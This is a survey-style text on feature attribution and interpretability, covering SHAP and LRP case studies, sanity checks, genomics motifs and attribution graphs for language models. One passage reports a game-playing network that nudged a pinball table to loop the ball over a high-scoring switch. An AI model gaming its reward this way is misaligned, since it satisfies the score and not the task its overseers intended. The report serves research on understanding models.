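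A written summary can make an explanation more pleasant to read without making it more useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a language model predicted whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to its three most influential features. It was right 53.3 percent of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9 percent of the time when a prose explanation was added, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Forecasts rose in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "rise" would have been right 46.7 percent of the time. The experiment had no condition without SHAP values, so it can't show how much they contributed.

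Clinical studies of SHAP often measure trust, satisfaction or use. In a survey for *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats, and 9 said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules, and that those who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). It notes that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and that the study didn't assess whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

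A change in trust doesn't show whether people understand a model better. A person who learns from an attribution that a model relies on snow should trust it less, although they can now predict it better. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. More trust is helpful only if it increases more for correct outputs than for incorrect ones, and the surveys of cardiologists and nurses don't measure this.

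In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many of the heart specialists interviewed felt that SHAP's explanations matched their clinical experience, which may be one reason clinicians like it. One approved of a chart that put a blood marker of heart failure first because this was "what I would have guessed at first glance". Another did not know what a SHAP value was, though most found the charts intuitive after a short explanation. A chart that matches a doctor's expectations is reassuring, but the doctor could have predicted that output without it. To find out whether SHAP helps clinicians predict a model, researchers would need to test clinicians on cases where the model departs from clinical judgment, and give the charts to only some of them.

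## What researchers have found, and wrongly found, with attributions

Researchers have made real discoveries with attributions, even though attributions may rarely help people predict what a model will do. Defenders take these discoveries as evidence that the methods explain something. They argue that scores unrelated to how a model works would hardly have led anyone to a hidden flaw in an image classifier or a pattern in how proteins bind to DNA. Some of these discoveries hold up well. But researchers have also obtained plausible attributions from networks that had learned nothing, and have published attributions as if they were facts about customers and hotel guests.

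### The source tag in the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that had apparently learned to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how careful examination showed that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that get the right answers from an unintended cue.

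In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very well.

To find out which pixels mattered, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the output and passes it back through the model, one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

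$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 8, they receive relevance of 6 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

The highest scores fell on the horse and its rider for the deep network, but on the lower left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

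The rule "a source tag means a horse" is short, true of the classifier, and predicts its response to new pictures. The heatmap alone showed only where the important pixels were. A person had to recognise the tag, and an experiment was needed to show that the tag was enough to change the answer. The most famous discovery in this field also concerns a model that isn't a deep network.

The same researchers did find a flaw in the deep network by sorting heatmaps automatically, after people had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes and missed it. Their procedure, SpRAy, shrinks the heatmaps for a class of images to a common size, groups similar ones together, and shows people the groups that stand out. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, it found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures. For aeroplanes,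 it showed that the deep network relied on the image borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software fills in the missing strips, which are usually plain blue around aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled these strips strongly affected the network's output.

In another case, LRP showed that a network playing a pinball video game had stopped using the pixels of the flippers. The heatmap didn't explain why, so the researchers again looked at the model's behaviour. They watched the games and saw the network nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely.

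### Binding motifs in DNA

Researchers in genomics have had a more ambitious kind of success, using attributions to make claims about biology. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Biologists know many motifs, but not the rules, or "syntax", for how their spacing and order affect binding. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a deep network called BPNet to predict from the DNA sequence alone where several of these proteins bind.

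A network of this kind doesn't come with a list of motifs. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* describes how researchers extract one:

1. DeepLIFT gives every letter of every sequence a score for its contribution to the predicted binding.
2. A program called TF-MoDISco collects the stretches with high scores and groups them by similarity.
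3. It merges each group into a motif.
4. Researchers compare the motifs with known ones, and check that the protein leaves a sharp footprint at those places in the experimental data.

The grouping matters because scores for a single sequence can be noisy, whereas a real motif appears in many places in the genome.

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* that attribution methods don't reveal the interactions that a network has learned. To find the syntax, researchers therefore also experiment on the network. For *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, researchers inserted 138 pairs of motifs into background sequences to see which pairs have a synergistic effect. They averaged the results over 100 sequences and five versions of each model, and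 repeated this for 189 cell types.

Avsec and colleagues found that one protein, Nanog, tends to bind at intervals that match the turns of the DNA helix. They also found that the proteins often cooperate in one direction, with one helping another to bind more than it is helped in return. They confirmed this cooperation in living cells by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change single letters of DNA. This is a stronger check than any test on a computer, because it could have revealed errors in the network as well as in how it was interpreted.

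Without such checks, the scores can mislead even when they describe the network correctly. Researchers often find active regions of the genome with an enzyme that cuts accessible DNA, but the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others. *ChromBPNet* shows that when a network learns from such data without correction, its contribution scores highlight the sequences the enzyme prefers. After a correction, the scores at the same location highlight the motifs of two transcription factors. The uncorrected scores accurately described what the network had learned, but someone who didn't know about the enzyme's preferences could easily have reported them as a biological finding.

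Individual sites are also less certain than the motifs. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants* (2019) compared DeepLIFT scores with another method's scores from the same experiment. Between them, the two methods picked out 51,730 sites as significant, but they agreed on only 20.4 percent of these. This is four times the overlap expected by chance, so the methods were detecting something in common, but the comparison doesn't show which was right about the rest. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest edition of a database of binding motifs, includes motifs for 240 transcription factors that DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco found in BPNet models, but only those supported by separate laboratory experiments on the proteins.

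### Surrogate models with a curve

The attribution methods that geneticists borrowed from image recognition work poorly when the output saturates. If a protein already occupies a site nearly all the time, making the site stronger barely changes binding. An additive explanation can't represent this levelling off, so it gives misleadingly small contributions or needs interaction terms between many pairs of DNA letters.

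Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced a method called SQUID to deal with this. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complicated one, as in LIME. SQUID's surrogate adds up the contributions of the letters, as LIME's does, but then passes the sum through a curve $g$, which it also learns:

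$$\hat f(x) = g\Bigl(\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i\Bigr).$$

No linear explanation fits the network $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ everywhere, but a surrogate with weights of 1 and 1 and the curve $g(s) = \min(1, s)$ matches it exactly. The AND network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has the same weights but a different curve, so a reader can tell the two networks apart from their surrogates, but not from their Shapley values. The OR of ten features has 1,023 interaction terms, but the surrogate needs only ten equal weights and one curve to represent it.

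To fit the surrogate, SQUID generates more than 100,000 variants of a DNA sequence and runs the network on all of them, according to Mindplex's *Quantitative genetics knowledge helps scientists understand what deep neural networks are learning*. It then analyses the results with software that geneticists built for laboratory experiments on mutated DNA. Compared with established attribution methods, SQUID found motifs that were more consistent across the genome and better predicted the effects of single-letter changes. The predictions are stronger evidence than the consistency, because a method can be consistently wrong.

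SQUID is still a local method, because the surrogate describes the network only in a region of sequences that the user chooses. A single curve also works only when the features act through a common sum. If the curve always rises, a feature with a positive weight can never lower the output, so the surrogate can't represent a light level that makes occupancy more likely at one hour and less likely at another. SQUID can add terms for pairs of letters, but this makes the explanation longer.

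SQUID's improvement came from dropping the assumption that contributions simply add up to the output, which supports the critics on that point. But SQUID also shows that a short, mostly additive explanation can describe a deep network quite well if its designers know what kind of nonlinearity to expect. Geneticists expected saturation because they know how proteins bind to DNA, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an image network combines its pixels.

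### Why these cases worked

In the horse photographs and the DNA sequences, the scores pointed to features that people could recognise. Anyone can recognise a source tag, and biologists had catalogued many motifs before BPNet existed. Each pattern also appeared in many examples, so a program could separate it from the noise in individual attributions. Most importantly, researchers could check their guess without relying on the attribution, by pasting a tag onto a car or mutating a cell. The same methods have a much worse record where researchers lack one of these advantages.

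### Maps that survive randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back, until all the learned weights were gone. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, though it did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives much the same map for a properly trained network as for one with random weights or shuffled training labels, the map can't help anyone debug the properly trained one.

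The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the ReLU units, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, as did those of a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. These maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network.

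When researchers randomized a network's layers from the top down, the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. But in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled. The outline remained because the formula multiplies an average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit in any network. The map for a white digit on a black background is therefore bound to look like the digit, even if the network has learned nothing. A person who sees the map may think that the network has found the right part of the image.

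Other researchers have qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP based on it do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a correct map and one that only traces edges will both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On such tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as the gradient did.

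So a method that fails the original test may still be useful, and passing is only weak evidence that a method works. A program that generated random scores from the network's weights would pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did.

### Looking for an unknown flaw

The horse tag suggests that attributions can reveal flaws nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately building flawed networks. For example, they trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to all the X-rays of children before puberty. They kept only networks that had clearly learned the shortcut, meaning that adding the tag to other X-rays changed the answer to "before puberty" more than 85 percent of the time. In the normal networks they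 trained for comparison, this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

The researchers then measured how closely each attribution map for a tagged X-ray resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their scale, identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0.

| Method | Networks that rely on the tag | Normal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
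| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The methods highlight the tag almost as much when the network doesn't rely on it as when it does. Among networks that identify dog breeds, the gradient's score was higher for the normal ones (0.76) than for the flawed ones (0.71). Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this kind of false alarm by cutting the tag out and pasting it elsewhere. None of the methods reliably detected a network's reliance on a blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight.

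To simulate an unknown flaw, the researchers looked at maps for X-rays without the tag and found nothing in them that revealed the problem. This is a harsh test, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. A person with the original data would probably come across some tagged images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

In a user study closer to practice, researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For the flawed classifier, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, so the maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject it. The SmoothGrad rating stayed at 3 when people were warned about possible flaws. People rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2, only when they were warned and shown results from TCAV,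 which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user names in advance. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), similarly found that attributions reflected a misleading background but left users uncertain about what to do.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly defends the methods, finding that explanations often contain information about whether a network relies on an unknown artefact, though in forms that people tend to miss. This agrees with the aeroplane case, where a program found what people had overlooked in the heatmaps. It suggests that the attributions were informative, but that inspecting them one at a time is a poor way to use them.

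### Additive methods on additive models

If an attribution method can't recover the contributions in a model that is a sum of separate parts, there is little reason to trust it on a deep network. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested this on 2,000 artificial formulas and on models trained on real data. When a part depended on several features, as $\log(x_2 x_3)$ does in $x_1 + \log(x_2 x_3)$, they compared its value with the sum of those features' scores.

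They measured the error as a cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. These are the results for networks built from separate smaller networks, whose outputs are added together:

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Criminal defendants | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.253 | 0.049 |

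For models that use a smooth curve for each part, LIME's error was between 0.709 and 0.949, while SHAP's was at most 0.003. On the artificial formulas, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer answer their question with a nuanced "no", and argue that we shouldn't expect a method that fails on these models to succeed on ordinary networks, which have more interactions.

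SHAP's results are better than this conclusion suggests. If the parts share no features, the exact Shapley values for each part's features always add up to that part's contribution. The remaining errors must therefore come from estimating the values, which gets harder as the number of features grows. But the test is lenient, because it checks only the sum for each group of interacting features. SHAP could divide the credit within a group unhelpfully and still get a perfect score.

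The methods whose scores added up most closely to the model's output didn't reliably give the most accurate contributions, so closeness to the output is a doubtful way to judge an explanation. On the home-equity data with smooth curves, the rank correlation between closeness to the output and accuracy of the contributions was only 0.2.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

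Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmon of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They cite the randomisation tests as the example for attributions, along with similar failures of most other interpretability methods. Their remedy is to apply a method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights, and to measure each time how good the explanation is. For attributions, the measure $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the features. The p-value is then

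$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where the count is the number of random networks whose explanation is at least as good as the trained one's. With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the trained network beats all 20.

Their own experiments concern probes rather than attributions. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property, such as the sentiment of a film review, from a network's internal values. In the language model BERT, probes for sentiment did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, they could do so only in the middle layers. Comparing probes with those on random networks therefore removes some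 false discoveries and keeps some findings that seem genuine. The same may not hold for attributions, but researchers who publish them could easily run the comparison.

A random network still computes some function, and its gradient is the correct slope of that function, so a plausible attribution for a random network can be correct. But it is a mistake to treat the attribution as evidence that the network has learned something.

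Méloux and colleagues regard the random comparison as a very low bar. They attribute the deeper problem to a lack of *identifiability*, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. The value function determines Shapley values uniquely, but those values often don't identify the network's mechanism. For example, the OR, AND and average networks all have the same Shapley values at (1, 1), so anyone who infers a mechanism from these values is choosing among several that fit.

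### From the model to the world

Many researchers use attributions to learn about their data and hardly think about the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42 percent clearly presented the results as facts about the world, such as which factors drive hotel guests' satisfaction, and that another 15 percent were ambiguous. Of the clear cases, 76 percent had appeared in leading journals.

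To see how wrong SHAP can be, the researchers simulated 5,000 loan applications, used a simple linear rule to decide approval, and trained a network that predicted the decisions with 86 percent accuracy. Under the rule, credit score matters most and being married helps slightly. One example applicant, John, is married and has a credit score of 761 and no late payments. SHAP gave the largest positive value to the late-payments feature and a negative value to being married. Across 100 applicants, SHAP was no better than random numbers at identifying the direction of each feature's effect or ranking the features by importance.

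These results combine two mistakes. One is to read the sign of a SHAP value as the direction of a feature's effect. Even for a linear model, the sign also depends on whether the feature is above or below average. John's late payments get a large positive value because he has none, while the simulated applicants have 12 on average. This is a reasonable explanation of why his score is above average, but it doesn't mean that late payments help. When people's values are spread evenly around the average, the sign of the SHAP value will match the direction of the effect only about half the time, even if the calculation is perfect. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average raised the average rank correlation with the true order of importance from near 0 to about 0.6.

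The negative score for marriage has another cause. John is married, which puts him above average on that variable, so a correct account of the approval rule would give his marriage a small positive score. In the simulated data, married applicants are more likely to have someone who guarantees the loan. The rule separates the two effects, but a network can predict well without doing so. A more accurate network helped, but even one with nearly perfect predictions didn't always give the right directions and rankings. This fits Oh and Jin's argument that a model can reach correct answers in a way unrelated to how the phenomenon works. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about data, and test those hypotheses by other means.

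### Explanations or sources of hypotheses?

The discoveries show that attributions can contain information about a model, but defenders need to show that attributions explain it. Researchers came to understand a rule about tags or a pattern of binding, and they could rely on it because they had tested it. An attribution can be a valuable hint without explaining anything, like a colleague's suggestion to "look in the corner of the picture". We also can't tell from successful cases how often attributions mislead researchers, because few people publish the leads that came to nothing.

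Attributions are therefore useful mainly as sources of hypotheses, and their usefulness depends on how easily those hypotheses can be tested. Pasting a tag onto a photograph takes minutes, so a misleading heatmap wastes little time. Genomics researchers can try out a motif on the network before they spend months on an experiment with cells, and software such as the toolkit described in *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) has made this routine. Testing a claim about what makes hotel guests satisfied requires a new study, and because that is expensive, many researchers have published the attribution instead.

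## Attribution between internal features of language models

Researchers can test hypotheses inside a language model as well as at its input, because they can change any number the model computes and see how its answer changes. Many use attribution to decide which internal parts to change. They hope to learn the steps that lead from the prompt to the answer, which scores for the words in the prompt don't show. Most of their methods use linear approximations that hold for a single prompt, so the critics' argument could apply to these methods too.

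A language model processes tokens in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total for each token, and later layers take this total as input. Activations are the numbers and vectors that the model computes along the way.

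### Attribution patching

The most direct way to find out whether an internal part matters is activation patching. Researchers might run a model on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and on another that asks the same about Oakland. They then run the Dallas prompt again, but replace one activation with its value from the Oakland prompt. If "Austin" becomes less likely, the answer depends on that activation. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the activation's values on the two prompts, and $M(a)$ the model's score for "Austin" when everything else stays the same. The effect is

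$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

Each replacement takes a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a large language model that has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot (a' - a).$$

This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The formula is gradient × input, with an internal activation in place of the input and the other prompt as the baseline. It is therefore a linear approximation at $a$, and can be badly wrong if the model's response is nonlinear between $a$ and $a'$.

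Kramár and colleagues found that this often happens in attention. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it could read, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match better. The weights sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its match score. If that score is 6 on the Dallas prompt and −2 on the Oakland prompt, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the sigmoid's slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the tangent predicts a change of −0.02. The input gradient of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is zero at (1, 1) because of the same saturation problem.

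To correct this, Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. In tests on Pythia-12B, an open model, this change greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that attribution patching missed.

Kramár and colleagues also found errors when an activation's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 percent too large, the estimated total is only 0.01. They therefore repeat the calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the gradient prevents the cancellation in some repetitions. They then use exact patching to check the activations with the largest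 estimates.

### Correcting for curvature

Recalculating the attention weights fixes only the first step after the replacement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. When they tried to correct the estimates for neurons using only the curvature of the neuron itself, the results were worse than with no correction. Their own method adds the next term of the Taylor series for the whole network:

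$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H\, \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. In the attention example, this only changes the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10. But they can also divide the distance from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.92, close to the true −0.88. Integrated Gradients deals with saturation at the input in much the same way, by following the model's response along a path.

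The table shows some of their results for attention heads. In the name task, a model has to complete a sentence by choosing the right name from two, and in the fact task it has to recall a fact. The figures are the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
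|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7 to 69 percent. The correction works well on prompts about names but hardly helps on prompts about facts. In theory, enough steps would remove the error, so either the output changes very abruptly on the factual prompts or something besides curvature contributes to the error.

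A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also shows that the estimate is unreliable. In GPT-2, one head that recognises repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. The correction for this head is larger than the estimate, and applying it moves the head up to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the estimates that fail this check. On the name task in GPT-2, this gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting every estimate, with 28 percent of the computation.

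A wrong estimate matters less here than in many uses of attribution, since one more run of the model gives the true effect. But even exact patching can miss heads that do the same job, because replacing either one alone changes nothing, just as removing either feature of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) changes nothing. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) suspect that heads often compensate for each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of its heads to change one answer, but fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from reacting.

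### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching can identify an important neuron without showing what the neuron does. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because they typically respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a more readable substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are internal features, which are patterns in the model's activations rather than parts of the input. At layer $\ell$, their activations $a^\ell$ and the transcoder's imitation $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

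$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\bigr), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the running total that the layer takes as input, and JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained the matrices $W$ to match the MLPs' outputs while keeping few internal features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. A person labels a feature by looking at texts that activate it, such as texts about Texas, and at the words it makes more likely.

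An attribution graph shows how the internal features affect each other on one prompt. The researchers build it in four steps:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale its activations. They treat these as constants from then on.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add an error term at each layer and token to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
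3. They calculate the direct effect of each active internal feature on the later ones and on the output.
4. They remove the parts of the graph with little influence on the output, and group similar internal features by hand.

Because the attention weights and scaling factors are now constants, the direct effects are linear. The effect of internal feature $s$ on internal feature $t$ is its activation times a fixed weight, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of these effects:

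$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

The sum also includes effects from the prompt's tokens and the error terms. This is a form of completeness that holds for every internal feature in the graph, not just the final output.

With the error terms, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate. The match also holds only for that one prompt, as it does for Golden's linear maps, which freeze similar parts of the model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

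### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Input attributions can't distinguish these possibilities, because "Dallas" and "capital" would matter in either case.

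The graph contains a path from internal features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to a group that makes the model output "Austin". Another path leads from the word "capital" to a group that promotes the names of capitals, which also contributes to "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

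To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues changed the internal features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model no longer answered with a capital. They made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group for California where the Texas group had been. When they suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento".

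The shortcut alone would not predict this answer, because the prompt still says "Dallas". The swap is therefore good evidence for the intermediate step, and it meets the test of prediction, which input attributions rarely do.

However, these interventions are somewhat artificial. Setting a group of internal features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers usually set them to negative multiples of their original values. They also choose which range of layers to intervene in, typically the one with the largest effect. The way the intervention works guarantees some of the effects on other internal features, so Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important evidence.

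### How closely the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured the match more systematically, mostly on a smaller research model with 18 layers. Without error terms, the transcoder's most likely next token was the same as the original model's in about half of cases. The match would probably be better on ordinary text, because they excluded easy cases, in which the original model was at least 80 percent confident.

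In another test, they removed each internal feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on the other internal features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Part of this agreement could be automatic, for the same reason as in the Dallas experiments.

Finally, they made the same changes to the activations of the original model and the substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). But the effects diverged quickly over further layers, especially in size. Researchers can therefore use a graph to roughly predict a change's effects a few layers later, but not much further.

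Some of these discrepancies may arise because the transcoder works differently from the model it imitates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the graph for Dallas directly explains the substitute, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. Matching outputs can't establish faithfulness, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The swap to California partly answers the objection because the researchers carried it out in the original model. It shows that something in the model plays the role of the Texas group, but not that the model's steps match the graph's in detail.

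The error terms cause a more practical problem, because nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refuses a request for malware even though the request's spelling is scrambled. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words is an error term, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request as harmful. Error terms are still large with newer transcoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs had a "replacement score" of 0.617 on 100 prompts, so more than a third of the influence on the output came from error terms.

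The graphs are also large, often with hundreds of internal features and tens of thousands of connections even after researchers remove minor parts. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which is roughly the share of important inputs that it accounts for without error terms. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. The simple diagram of the path from Dallas to Austin is even smaller because the researchers left out the parts they considered boring.

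People have to do most of this simplification by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows that language models can usefully label and group the internal features, though it tested only one model and compared the results with 15 existing graphs.

Other researchers can now make graphs themselves. Anthropic has released software for this, but its own research fellows wrote it with help from two of the original researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. *CLT-Forge* (2026), funded partly by German and Canadian public bodies, provides a separate library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs. Outsiders can use these tools to test the method on open models, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are not public.

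### Why a head attends where it does

The graphs treat attention weights as constants, so they show what information a head moved but not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this made the graphs essentially useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appears earlier in the text, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model looked back at that word rather than another.

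Kamath and colleagues extended the method to answer such questions. They use the fact that a head's match score is a product of the activations at two tokens. If the activations at the current token are a sum of internal features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and those at the earlier token are a sum of $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\mathsf T} W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

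plus terms for constants and errors. $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Each term is an interaction between one internal feature at each token, so a single score for each internal feature wouldn't be enough. The cost is length, since 100 internal features at each token give 10,000 pairs.

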